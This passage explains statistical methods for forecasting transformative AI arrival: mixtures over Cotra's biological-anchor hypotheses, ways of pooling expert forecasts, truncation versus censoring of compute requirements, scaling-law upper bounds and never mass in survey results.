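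A distribution over the doubling time would have helped only if it was wide enough. If Cotra had treated the range of 13 to 36 months from the older fields as an 80% interval, a lognormal fitted to it would have given a 0.4% chance of a doubling time of 7.6 months or less. Treating the range as a 50% interval raises that chance to 8%. The 50% interval would have been more reasonable, because both ends of the range came from fields other than the one being forecast. With that interval and Davidson's original rate for physical compute, the chance of crossing those 12 orders of magnitude by 2036 would have been about 8%.

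## Using a mixture when hypotheses disagree

Cotra treated growth as known but took great care over the compute requirement. She had several theories of what determines it, and the best guesses under them differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. She gave each theory its own distribution and a weight, then added the weighted distributions to form a mixture.

If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and density fᵢ(x), the density of the mixture is

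f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …,

where the weights sum to one. Cumulative probabilities add in the same way, so the chance that a given amount of compute is enough is the weighted average of the chances under each hypothesis. A simulation draws from a mixture in two steps. It picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a value from that hypothesis's distribution alone.

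### What a single curve destroys

Suppose one theory puts the compute requirement near 1e28 FLOP and another puts it near 1e36. Each gives a lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and the modeler finds both theories equally plausible. On a log10 scale, the mixture has a mean of 32 and a variance of 17, which is the average variance within the hypotheses (1) plus the variance between their centres (4²). A modeler who wants a single lognormal might match that mean and variance, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 OOM.

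The mixture puts about 2% of its probability between 1e30 and 1e34 FLOP, and the single lognormal puts 37% there. Under either theory, the requirement is unlikely to fall in that range. The table shows how this difference affects the threshold model's results, assuming effective compute grows tenfold a year from 1e26 FLOP.

| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Chance of arrival, mixture | Chance of arrival, single lognormal |
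|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e26 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 1e28 | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 1e30 | 49% | 31% |
| 8 | 1e34 | 51% | 69% |
| 10 | 1e36 | 75% | 83% |

The two forecasts differ even more after some time has passed. If the system hasn't arrived by year 4, the low theory is almost certainly wrong, so the mixture gives a 4% chance of arrival in the following four years, while the single lognormal gives 54%.

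Both distributions have a median of 1e32 FLOP, but the mixture's median is nearly meaningless because it is so sensitive to the weights. Moving the weights from 50:50 to 55:45 in favour of the low theory lowers it to about 1e29.3, and moving them equally far towards the high theory raises it to about 1e34.7. The two resulting median arrival dates are more than five years apart, yet nobody could defend one choice of weights over the other. A forecaster with a distribution like this should report the two clusters of dates and the weight on each.

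### Doubt about the hypothesis and variation within it

The weights in a mixture represent doubt about which hypothesis is true, so each run applies a single hypothesis to all cases. Real variation between cases has to be modeled differently, even when the numbers look the same.

Suppose ten companies each train a system with 1e30 FLOP. If the same theory applies to all ten companies but we don't know which of the two is right, the chance that at least one company succeeds is about 49%, because they all succeed or fail for the same reason. If the requirement instead depends on a company's design, and each design independently has an even chance of needing about 1e28 or about 1e36 FLOP, that chance is 99.9%. A modeler who draws the hypothesis separately for each company has assumed the second situation, perhaps without noticing.

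The distinction also determines which evidence would help. Better measurements of the brain would narrow several of Cotra's distributions but reveal little about how long an AI must wait for useful feedback during training. Evidence about that delay would change the weights on the hypotheses.

### The six hypotheses in Cotra's distribution

Cotra asked how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. Each of her hypotheses starts from a biological quantity, which she called an anchor.

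| Hypothesis | Basis for the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Shape on the log scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | Stretched towards high values | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 1e31 | Wide | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | Narrower | 10% |
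| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | Wide | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | Wide | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | Stretched towards low values | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | No estimate | Placeholder | 10% |

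The neural network distributions are wide partly because a tenfold error in model size becomes nearly a hundredfold error in training compute. A larger model performs more operations per second of experience and also needs more experience. The genome distribution is narrower because its parameter count starts from a figure biologists know well, about 750 million bytes.

For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplied 1e15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 1e24 FLOP, then multiplied this by an uncertain factor with a median of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. The factor is so large partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on as much text as a person would read in about 100 lifetimes. It is also large because human-made devices tend to cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The resulting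 median is 1e27 FLOP, but her cut-off at low compute raises it to 1e28.

The uncertain factor follows a skewed lognormal distribution, so its logarithm has the density

2φ(z)Φ(αz)/ω, with z = (x − ξ)/ω,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal, ξ sets the position and ω the width. A positive α stretches the curve to the right and a negative one stretches it to the left. Cotra chose a right skew because if a thousand brain-lifetimes of computation aren't enough, the requirement could be far higher.

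The evolution hypothesis has the opposite skew. She assumed about 1e21 animals alive at any time, each with a brain like a tiny worm's that performs 1e4 FLOP per second, over 1e16 seconds, for a total of 1e41 FLOP. She thought this would probably be enough computation and that far less might also be enough, so the probability falls off slowly below the median. She could have lowered the median too, since engineers can use smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability than nature did. She left it unchanged partly to make up for computation she might have missed, and admitted this was a fudge.

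### How she argued for the weights

Cotra started with the total probability and worked down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon network or a hypothesis requiring less compute would. She called the long-horizon network a "naive default" because it assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary scaling of data with model size, and no shortcuts in training. For a hypothesis requiring less compute to be right, one of these assumptions has to be wrong.

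She then judged the cheaper hypotheses one at a time:

- The lifetime hypothesis got 5%. It implies that a company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and several companies could afford that.
- The short-horizon network got 20%, because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training.
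- The genome hypothesis got 10%. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact model. If the hypothesis were right, a model that learns new video games as fast as a person should have cost only a few million dollars to train, and nobody had produced one.
- The medium-horizon network got 30%, the most of any. Human feedback and breaking tasks into steps seemed likely to shorten the horizon from months to hours or days, but less likely to shorten it to minutes.

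These four weights add up to 65%. Subtracting that from 80% leaves 15% for the long horizon, and subtracting 80% from 90% leaves 10% for evolution. This method is good because it's easier to judge whether a given amount of compute would be enough than to compare six unfamiliar theories directly. But any error in the totals carries over into the two remaining weights, and Cotra could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one in three.

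### Why the mixture has only one peak

The medians of Cotra's hypotheses range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, but this wide range doesn't guarantee that her combined distribution has several peaks. Two lognormals with equal weights and equal standard deviations form two peaks only if their medians are more than two standard deviations apart. The medians of her neural network hypotheses are about 3.5 OOM apart, so they would form separate peaks only if their standard deviations were below 1.75 OOM.

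A rough reconstruction of the mixture models each of the six hypotheses as a symmetric lognormal with the median and weight in the table, ignoring the skew and the cut-off at low compute. The standard deviation is 5 OOM for the lifetime and evolution hypotheses and 3 OOM for the other four. The resulting mixture gives a 50% chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough, in line with Cotra's own distribution. Its density rises from about 3% per OOM at 1e28 FLOP to 8% at 1e34, then falls to about 3% at 1e40, without a dip. If every standard deviation were 1 OOM, only the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses would merge, leaving five peaks, with the one near 1e28 FLOP barely visible.

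About half of the variance in the reconstruction comes from differences between the hypotheses and half from uncertainty within them. A single lognormal with the same mean and variance, again leaving 10% for "none of these", gives a 16% chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough, compared with 14% for the mixture. At 1e40 FLOP, the lognormal gives 78% and the mixture 79%. The mixture therefore barely changes the shape of the distribution, but it lets a reader who disagrees with one part change that part and see how the result changes. For example, lowering Cotra's 80% to one in three and moving the difference to the evolution hypothesis reduces the chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough from 50% to about 27%.

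*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses the hypotheses in this way. It argues that METR's results rule out the short horizon, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. It also argues that a horizon of years is unlikely, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. METR's results are indirect evidence, because METR's time horizons and Cotra's horizon lengths measure different things.

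If the argument is right, removing only the short horizon raises the reconstruction's median by about 1.2 orders of magnitude, but removing the long horizon as well leaves it only half an order of magnitude above the original. The essay similarly reports that keeping only the middle hypothesis in Cotra's model barely changes the estimates, because the high and low ones cancel out. This holds for the median but not for the probability of early arrival. In the reconstruction, keeping only the medium horizon lowers the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough from 6.5% to 1.5%.

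### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He noted that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast advanced AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He concluded that a biological figure shouldn't be the median of any distribution, however wide, and that combining several such figures doesn't help because the method behind each is fundamentally wrong.

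He also denied that the errors were equally likely in both directions. Repeating evolution requires no understanding of how minds work, so researchers who learn anything about the subject should find a method that needs less computation. He suggested that people who insisted on using biology imagine a range between two bad anchors, the computation used by evolution and the computation needed to run a single brain. The requirement moves down from the first towards the second as knowledge grows.

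This objection concerns an error that all the components may share, which changing the weights cannot remove. Lowering all six medians by 3 OOM lowers the mixture's median by about 3 OOM whatever the weights are. At Cotra's growth rate of 0.4 OOM a year, that brings the forecast forward by seven or eight years. Yudkowsky's point about direction is most persuasive for the evolution hypothesis, where Cotra saw ways to do better than evolution but didn't lower the median.

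*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, collects several replies. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, said he would be interested in a forecast based on power use if AI had steadily improved as its useful power consumption rose, and had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power. He thought AI's record with computation did fit this pattern. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that growth in compute explains more of AI's past progress than growth in human research effort, and that extra compute also helps researchers find better methods. If so, the amount of compute is useful for forecasting even when nobody knows which method will work.

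Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether old methods could match new ones given more compute. A simple chatbot from the 1960s wouldn't match GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that each method improves with compute only up to a point, and that new methods mainly extend the range over which more compute helps. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different methods. This is the main point of dispute, because the anchors are useful only if some such relation exists.

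Events since then support parts of both positions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky seemed to predict has not appeared, and that compute has remained a good measure of progress. But if current forecasts are roughly correct, he was right to expect advanced AI sooner than the 2050s. The record supports measuring progress in compute more than it supports any of the six medians, since nobody has yet trained a transformative model and seen how much compute it required.

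### Combining two experts

A modeler faces the same choice when experts disagree. Suppose expert A gives a lognormal for the compute requirement with a median of 1e29 FLOP, and expert B gives one with a median of 1e33. Both have a standard deviation of 2 OOM. There are three common ways to combine them with equal weights:

- A mixture, also called a linear pool, averages their probabilities. At 1e29 FLOP, A gives a 50% chance that the compute is enough and B gives 2.3%, so the mixture gives 26%.
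- Averaging quantiles takes the average of their medians, then of their 10th percentiles, and so on, here on the logarithmic scale. The result is a lognormal with a median of 1e31 FLOP and the same standard deviation of 2 OOM.
- Averaging log-odds works on the odds of each probability. At 1e29 FLOP, A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 43. The geometric mean is 1 to 6.6, a probability of 13%.

| Compute (FLOP) | Expert A | Expert B | Mixture | Averaged quantiles | Averaged log-odds |
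|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 16% | 0.1% | 8% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 1e29 | 50% | 2.3% | 26% | 16% | 13% |
| 1e31 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1e35 | 99.9% | 84% | 92% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

All three methods give the same median, but the probability that 1e27 FLOP is enough is five times as high with the mixture as with averaged log-odds. The mixture's 80% interval is 7.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) wide. Averaging quantiles gives an interval of 5.1 OOM, the same width as each expert's, and averaging log-odds gives one of 4.6 OOM, narrower than either expert's.

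The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If A thinks current methods will scale and B thinks a fundamental breakthrough is needed, one of them is probably wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between them. A mixture suits this case because it keeps both possibilities. If they accept the same theory and differ only because each has made small errors in estimating its inputs, averaging their quantiles is more sensible, since the errors should partly cancel. A mixture would then be too wide, because it treats every difference in judgment as a rival theory.

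Averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to an expert who is nearly certain. If expert A gives a 10% chance of arrival this year and expert B gives 0.01%, the mixture gives 5% and averaging log-odds gives 0.3%. If B says zero, averaging log-odds gives zero whatever A thinks. That is reasonable if B has decisive evidence, but dangerous if B has just rounded a small number down. For a forecast meant to warn of early arrival, the mixture is usually safer, provided the modeler also reports what each expert said.

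### Choosing weights for overlapping hypotheses

The weights in a mixture must apply to mutually exclusive hypotheses, and Cotra's aren't naturally exclusive. If the amount of compute the short-horizon hypothesis predicts is enough, the larger amount the evolution hypothesis predicts should be enough too. Cotra dealt with this by asking which hypothesis best predicts the minimum compute required.

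If a modeler asked only "Would this much compute work?" for each hypothesis, the answers would be cumulative probabilities, which are very different from Cotra's weights. Adding up her weights, starting with the hypothesis that requires the least compute, gives 5%, 25%, 35%, 65%, 80% and 90%. These sum to 300%, so the modeler might divide each by three to get weights. The evolution hypothesis would then have a weight of 30% instead of 10%, and the long-horizon hypothesis 27% instead of 15%. In the reconstruction, this raises the median compute requirement by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, which delays the forecast by four years at Cotra's growth rate.

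Overlapping distributions also make it hard to tell which hypothesis the evidence supports. If the requirement turned out to be 1e34 FLOP, the reconstruction would give the medium-horizon network a 48% chance of being the right hypothesis, the short-horizon network 20% and the genome 16%. Cotra counted any training run within a hypothesis's range as a success for that hypothesis, whatever method it used. The hypotheses are therefore closer to labels for amounts of compute than to theories of how AI works. Two of them can easily describe the same possibility, in which case they should share one weight.

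Giving every hypothesis the same weight doesn't avoid these judgments, because the result depends on how the modeler divides the hypotheses. Epoch AI describes Cotra's framework as four anchors, one of which, the neural network anchor, has three versions. Cotra gave those three versions a combined weight of 65%. Dividing her 90% equally among six hypotheses gives them 45%, while dividing it equally among four anchors gives them 22.5%. In the reconstruction, the chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough is 14% with Cotra's weights, 18% with six equal weights and 21% with four. Much of the increase comes from the lifetime hypothesis, whose weight rises from 5% to 15% or 22.5% although the evidence against it hasn't changed.

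*Biological Anchors* tried something similar, dropping the genome hypothesis and giving the other five 20% each. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065, but the paper also changed its assumptions about spending, economic growth, algorithms and the price of compute. In the reconstruction, the new weights alone lower the median requirement by half an order of magnitude, so the delay probably came from the other changes. A run that tests a set of weights should keep all other assumptions fixed.

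### Drawing a hypothesis in each run

Averaging the inputs before running the simulation can hide the disagreement between hypotheses, even when the weights are good. In the example with requirements near 1e28 and 1e36 FLOP, drawing a value from each distribution and averaging their logarithms puts 99.5% of the results between 1e30 and 1e34, compared with 2% for the mixture.

The mistake is harder to see when a hypothesis affects several inputs. Suppose one theory implies a requirement of 1e30 FLOP and growth of 1 OOM a year, while its equally plausible rival implies 1e34 FLOP and half an OOM a year. Starting from 1e26 FLOP, the system arrives after 4 years under one theory and after 16 under the other. The modeler might handle this in three ways:

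| Method | Years until arrival | Chance of arrival within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one hypothesis per run and take both inputs from it | 4 or 16, equally likely | 50% |
| Draw each input separately | 4 (25%), 8 (50%) or 16 (25%) | 25% |
| Average the inputs first (1e32 FLOP and 0.75 OOM a year) | 8 | 0% |

When the inputs are drawn separately, half of the runs combine a low requirement with slow growth or a high requirement with fast growth, and neither theory predicts those combinations. The modeler can avoid this by drawing the hypothesis at the start of each run and keeping it until the run ends. *AI 2027*'s model treated its accelerating, steady and slowing growth curves as alternatives of this kind. Recording the hypothesis with each result also lets the modeler report a separate arrival date for each theory, so readers who prefer other weights can recalculate the forecast without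 rerunning the model.

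## Setting bounds and allowing for never

A mixture as wide as Cotra's gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers have already used without producing the system, and some to amounts that nobody may ever be able to afford. Developers' failure to produce the system so far is evidence about how much compute it requires. The amounts that may never be affordable mostly raise the question of how to count and report an event that may not happen.

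### Truncation, clipping and censoring

A modeler can impose a bound on a distribution in three ways:

- Truncation removes the probability beyond the bound and rescales the rest so that it sums to one. In a simulation, the modeler throws away any draw beyond the bound and draws again.
- Clipping moves every draw beyond the bound onto the bound itself. A spreadsheet formula that takes the larger of the draw and the bound does this, often without the modeler intending it.
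- Censoring keeps the probability but records only that the value lies beyond the bound. A simulation that stops in 2100 and reports "after 2100" is censoring its results.

Suppose the requirement from the threshold model, which has a median of 1e30 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 OOM, is given a lower bound of 1e27 FLOP. The bound is one standard deviation below the median, so truncation removes 15.9% of the probability and leaves 84.1%. The chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough falls from 36.9% to (36.9 − 15.9)/84.1, or 25%. The median rises to the old 57.9th percentile, or 1e30.6 FLOP, which has half of the remaining probability on each side.

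| Lower bound at 1e27 FLOP | 10th percentile | Median | Chance that 1e27 FLOP is enough | Chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1e26.2 | 1e30 | 16% | 37% |
| Truncation | 1e27.9 | 1e30.6 | 0% | 25% |
| Clipping | 1e27 | 1e30 | 16% | 37% |
| Censoring | "below 1e27" | 1e30 | 16% | 37% |

Clipping doesn't change the median, but it moves all the probability beyond the bound onto the bound itself. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from 1e26 FLOP, the clipped forecast gives no chance of arrival during the first year and then a 16% chance at the moment compute reaches 1e27. Clipping makes sense only when the real quantity stops at the limit, as when a company that would like to spend more than its budget spends exactly its budget.

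Truncation is right when evidence rules out the values beyond the bound. That is often true at the low end of a requirement distribution and rarely true at the high end. In the example, there is a 16% chance that the system needs more than 1e33 FLOP. If developers will never be able to use more than that, truncating at 1e33 would raise the chance that the system ever arrives from 84% to 100%, and the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough from 25% to 30%. Neither change is justified, because a limit on how much compute developers can use is not evidence about how much the system needs. The modeler should instead censor the runs in which the requirement exceeds 1e33 FLOP and count them as "no arrival".

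### Cotra's cut at low compute

Cotra's argument for a lower bound was economic. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP and $1 million to train. AI companies could have spent far more than that if they had expected large profits. Cotra reasoned that if 1e23 FLOP or slightly more were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or at least something with a massive economic impact.

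She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP and left the probability of requirements above 1e27 FLOP unchanged. Between the two, the share of probability she kept rises linearly with the logarithm of FLOP, from a quarter at 1e24 to half at 1e25 and three-quarters at 1e26. She then rescaled each hypothesis's probabilities to sum to one.

In the worked example, this ramp removes 6% of the probability, compared with 16% for the sharp cut at 1e27. The median rises only to 1e30.2 FLOP, and the chance that 1e29 is enough falls from 37% to 33%. A sharp cut at 1e25, the middle of the ramp, gives nearly the same results.

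The cut matters most for hypotheses that predict a low requirement. It removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis, which is based on the computation in one human upbringing, and about 10% in the short-horizon neural network hypothesis. The other four hypotheses lost less than 5% each.

### Why a hypothesis that loses probability should lose weight

A hypothesis that gave 30% of its probability to something that didn't happen has made a worse prediction than one that gave it almost none. Bayes' rule says by how much to lower its weight. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and keeps a share sᵢ of its probability after the cut, its new weight is

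wᵢsᵢ / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …).

The earlier mixture gave equal weight to two theories, one putting the requirement near 1e28 FLOP and the other near 1e36, each with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. If we learn that 1e28 FLOP isn't enough, the low theory loses half its probability and the high theory loses almost none, so the weights move from 50:50 to 33:67. The chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough falls from 49% to 32%. If the modeler instead truncates each theory separately and keeps the weights at 50:50, that chance falls only to 48%, because the weights ignore the evidence against the low theory.

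A single line of code can introduce this mistake into a simulation. If a run picks the low theory and draws a value below the cut, the program should discard the whole run and pick a theory again. If it redraws only the value, the theories keep their original weights.

Charts can also hide the loss. Cotra warned that her plotting software rescaled every curve to the same area, so a hypothesis that had lost its low end looked taller when it should have looked less likely. She allowed for the loss when she chose the weights, but she used judgment instead of the formula. To explain the lifetime hypothesis's final weight of 5%, she described the evidence against it as "almost a factor of ~2", but losing 30% of its probability implies a factor of only about 1.4. Under the formula, its weight before the cut would have been about 7%.

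### Whether "not achieved yet" justifies a sharp cut

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, faced the same problem when the largest training run had used about 1e25 FLOP. They considered cutting off the distribution below that point and rescaling the rest, but objected that the density would then jump from zero to a substantial value. Most people who saw 1e25 FLOP produce nothing close to a transformative system would also doubt that slightly more would be enough.

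The general method multiplies the density at each value by the chance that nobody would have succeeded by now if that value were the true requirement. A sharp cut sets this chance to 0 below the largest run and 1 above it. Cotra's ramp is a guess at a smoother rise from 0 to 1.

A compute requirement below the largest run so far can't be ruled out, because one training run is a poor test. The developers might have had enough compute but the wrong data or design. Suppose each run with enough compute has a 10% chance of getting everything else right. Then 90% of the probability at that level remains after one failed run, 35% after ten, and 4% after thirty. Epoch AI dates the first model above 1e26 FLOP to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Far fewer have come close to the current maximum, so the evidence is much stronger against a requirement of 1e26 than against one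 just below the record. Thirty runs are also weaker evidence than thirty independent tests, because the companies use similar methods.

The evidence against requirements just above the largest training run comes instead from how far today's systems fall short of being transformative, and it is weaker now than in 2023. METR's finding that AI has helped roughly double the pace of model improvement at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that current systems are nowhere near transformative. A modeler in 2026 has good reason to discount requirements well below the largest run, but less reason than Barnett and Besiroglu had to discount those just above it.

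In their own solution, Barnett and Besiroglu treat the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate rises as a power of the compute in the largest run. Every period without an arrival lowers the estimated rate, most strongly at levels of compute close to those already tried. They then use the chance of an arrival within one year at each level as the new distribution for the compute requirement. This removes the jump, but the exponent of the power law controls how far the update spreads, and they left it as a free parameter. They said they had no principled way of doing the update.

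### Where the cut would fall now

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Unofficial estimates for 2026 are higher. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* calculated about 1.3e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. Another post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses the same figure. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed it. For physical compute with current algorithms, a cut would fall around 1e27 FLOP.

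There is some reason to make the bound gradual. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of the largest runs, which it attributes to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving performance. If those are the reasons, the highest levels of compute have had few real tests.

Cotra's distribution, however, is for 2020 algorithms, so the modeler has to convert the largest run into 2020 terms before using it as a bound. The conversion depends on how fast algorithms improved. With Epoch AI's range for language models, five years of progress gives:

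| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Gain over five years | Grok 4's compute in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 20-fold | 1e28 FLOP |
| 8 months | 180-fold | 9e28 FLOP |
| 5 months | 4,100-fold | 2e30 FLOP |

The cut is therefore uncertain by more than two orders of magnitude, and it also changes quickly. The unofficial 2026 estimate, with one more year of progress at the middle rate, is about 7e29 FLOP.

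The simplest approach is to check each run separately. The program draws a rate of algorithmic progress and a requirement, calculates the effective compute available today under that rate, and discards the run if the requirement is already met. In the worked example, a cut at 1e28 FLOP discards 25% of the runs and a cut at 2e30 FLOP discards 54%. Runs with fast algorithmic progress are therefore less likely to survive. This is appropriate because, if we still have no transformative system, either the requirement is high or the measured gains in efficiency count for less towards it than they seem to.

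A sharp cut at 1e29 FLOP removes about 10% of the probability in the previous section's rough reconstruction of Cotra's mixture. The lifetime hypothesis falls from 5% to 2.3% and the short-horizon network from 20% to 17%. The chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough drops from 50% to 45%. "None of these" rises from 10% to 11%, so ruling out routes that need little compute also makes it slightly more likely that every route needs too much.

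### The 10% above every hypothesis

That 10% was Cotra's estimate of the chance that the requirement exceeds even her evolution hypothesis, which has a median of 1e41 FLOP. She thought 25% would be defensible but didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

She mainly argued that AI had already matched some products of evolution with far less computation. She estimated that animal brains together performed about 3e24 FLOP every second, which is more than AlphaStar's entire training used. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. She also doubted that even an expert could be confident that a training run almost 20 OOM larger than anyone could afford would fail, since hardly anyone had thought seriously about runs that large.

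Cotra had no way to estimate how large the requirement would be if all her hypotheses failed. Her charts show a curve for this possibility, but its position is arbitrary and has no effect on the forecast. She assumed that in this case nobody would develop transformative AI this century, and called the assumption "somewhat conservative". This is a good example of censoring, because she specified only what the forecast needed and did not invent values for the rest.

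Her forecast gives a 78% chance of arrival before 2100, which leaves 22% for later or never. The residual accounts for 10 of those points. The other 12 come from runs in which one of the hypotheses is right but the compute is still too expensive in 2100, so they depend on her growth assumptions. Davidson's 2023 simulation had a somewhat higher median requirement, about 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, but it allowed for faster growth and gave an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100.

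Raising the residual from 10% to 25%, and shrinking everything else in proportion, multiplies each of Cotra's probabilities by 0.75/0.90. The chance by 2030 falls only from 8% to 7%, but the chance by 2050 falls from 47% to 39% and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 65%. The median moves from 2052 to the year when her original curve reaches 60%. Based on her published figures, that year is between 2059 and 2069 if the curve keeps flattening. Cotra considered both residuals defensible, but their medians are at least seven years apart.

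### Deriving an upper bound from scaling laws

In their paper on Epoch AI's Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu try to derive the upper end from an argument instead of guessing it. If an AI can produce long texts that an expert can't tell from a skilled person's, it must be at least as competent as that person. But an AI can be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays Go brilliantly in a style no human would use. Imitating people perfectly is therefore at least as hard as matching their ability, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

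The calculation has three steps:

1. A scaling law predicts how a language model's error falls as its training compute grows. Part of the error is irreducible, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The rest measures how much the model's text differs from real text.
2. The smaller this difference, the more text a judge needs to tell the two apart. An ideal judge who wants a given level of confidence needs an amount of text inversely proportional to the difference. Human judges need more, by a "slowdown" factor.
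3. The modeler chooses how long a text must be before passing this test counts as transformative, then works backwards to the compute.

Barnett and Besiroglu used a lognormal for the length, with its 15th percentile at 3,129 tokens and its 85th at 141,714, roughly the range from a short paper to a long book. They used almost exactly the same lognormal for the slowdown as Epoch AI's interactive model, described earlier. Under their scaling law, the reducible error falls so slowly that a text ten times as long requires about 6.5 OOM more compute. Moderate uncertainty about the text therefore becomes very large uncertainty about the compute. These inputs give a median of roughly 1e35 FLOP with a standard deviation of about 7 OOM.

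The result is a distribution over upper bounds, which Barnett and Besiroglu call a "(soft) upper bound". Truncating the requirement at its median, or at any other single value, would be a mistake. If U is the compute that imitation needs and R is the requirement, then R can't exceed U, so a given amount of compute is at least as likely to be enough as the Direct Approach estimates. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. If the other inputs are right, the chance is at least 70% and the median is 2036 or earlier. Epoch AI's staff don't treat the model's figures as their overall view, because the defaults only extrapolate past trends.

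The bound is soft because it assumes that the scaling law holds for many more orders of magnitude and that imitating text is enough to transform the economy. It is also too uncertain to remove Cotra's residual, since a lognormal with a median of 1e35 FLOP and a standard deviation of 7 OOM still gives about a 20% chance that the upper bound lies above 1e41. The method does provide a way to reduce this uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring how quickly trained people can distinguish human text from a model's, which would directly narrow the range of estimates for the slowdown factor.

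### When a bound decides the answer

A hard upper bound on an input can rule out some outcomes before the simulation starts. In Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion, the distance to the limits of software is uniformly distributed between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency. Forethought equates each order of magnitude with one year of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. No run can therefore contain more than 16 years of progress, however fast software improves.

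Forethought concludes that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as today and might be 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. The simulation provides evidence for the first two claims. It can't test the third, because thirty years of progress in one year would need 30 OOM and the input has an upper bound of 16. Even with more runs, or different distributions for the speed-up and the returns to research, the simulated probability of that outcome would be exactly zero.

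Forethought acknowledges that such an outcome would need 30 OOM of efficiency gains or a new paradigm, and that the model underestimates the tails in both directions. The case against thirty years therefore rests entirely on the evidence for the bound, which is a list of possible improvements over human learning, such as better data and fewer physical constraints than the brain. The estimates for these improvements added up to between 4 and 14 OOM beyond human learning. Forethought lowered the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Without that adjustment, the upper bound would have been 20 OOM instead of 16, which would allow eighteen years but still exclude thirty.

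Before running a model, it's worth setting every input to its most extreme value and noting which outcomes remain impossible. If one of those outcomes matters, the modeler can state the assumption that it can't happen, or add a component with a small weight and no such bound. In an AI forecast, that component might represent a paradigm shift.

### The arithmetic of never mass

Never mass is the probability that the event doesn't happen at all, or not within the period the model covers. If n is the never mass and G(t) is the chance of arrival by year t given that it does arrive in that period, the overall chance is

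F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the probability of an event and its timing if it occurs. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

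| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), around 2057. The institute's heading contains the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so a reader who missed the condition would think the panel expected AGI seven years sooner than it does. A group of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, also gave about 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

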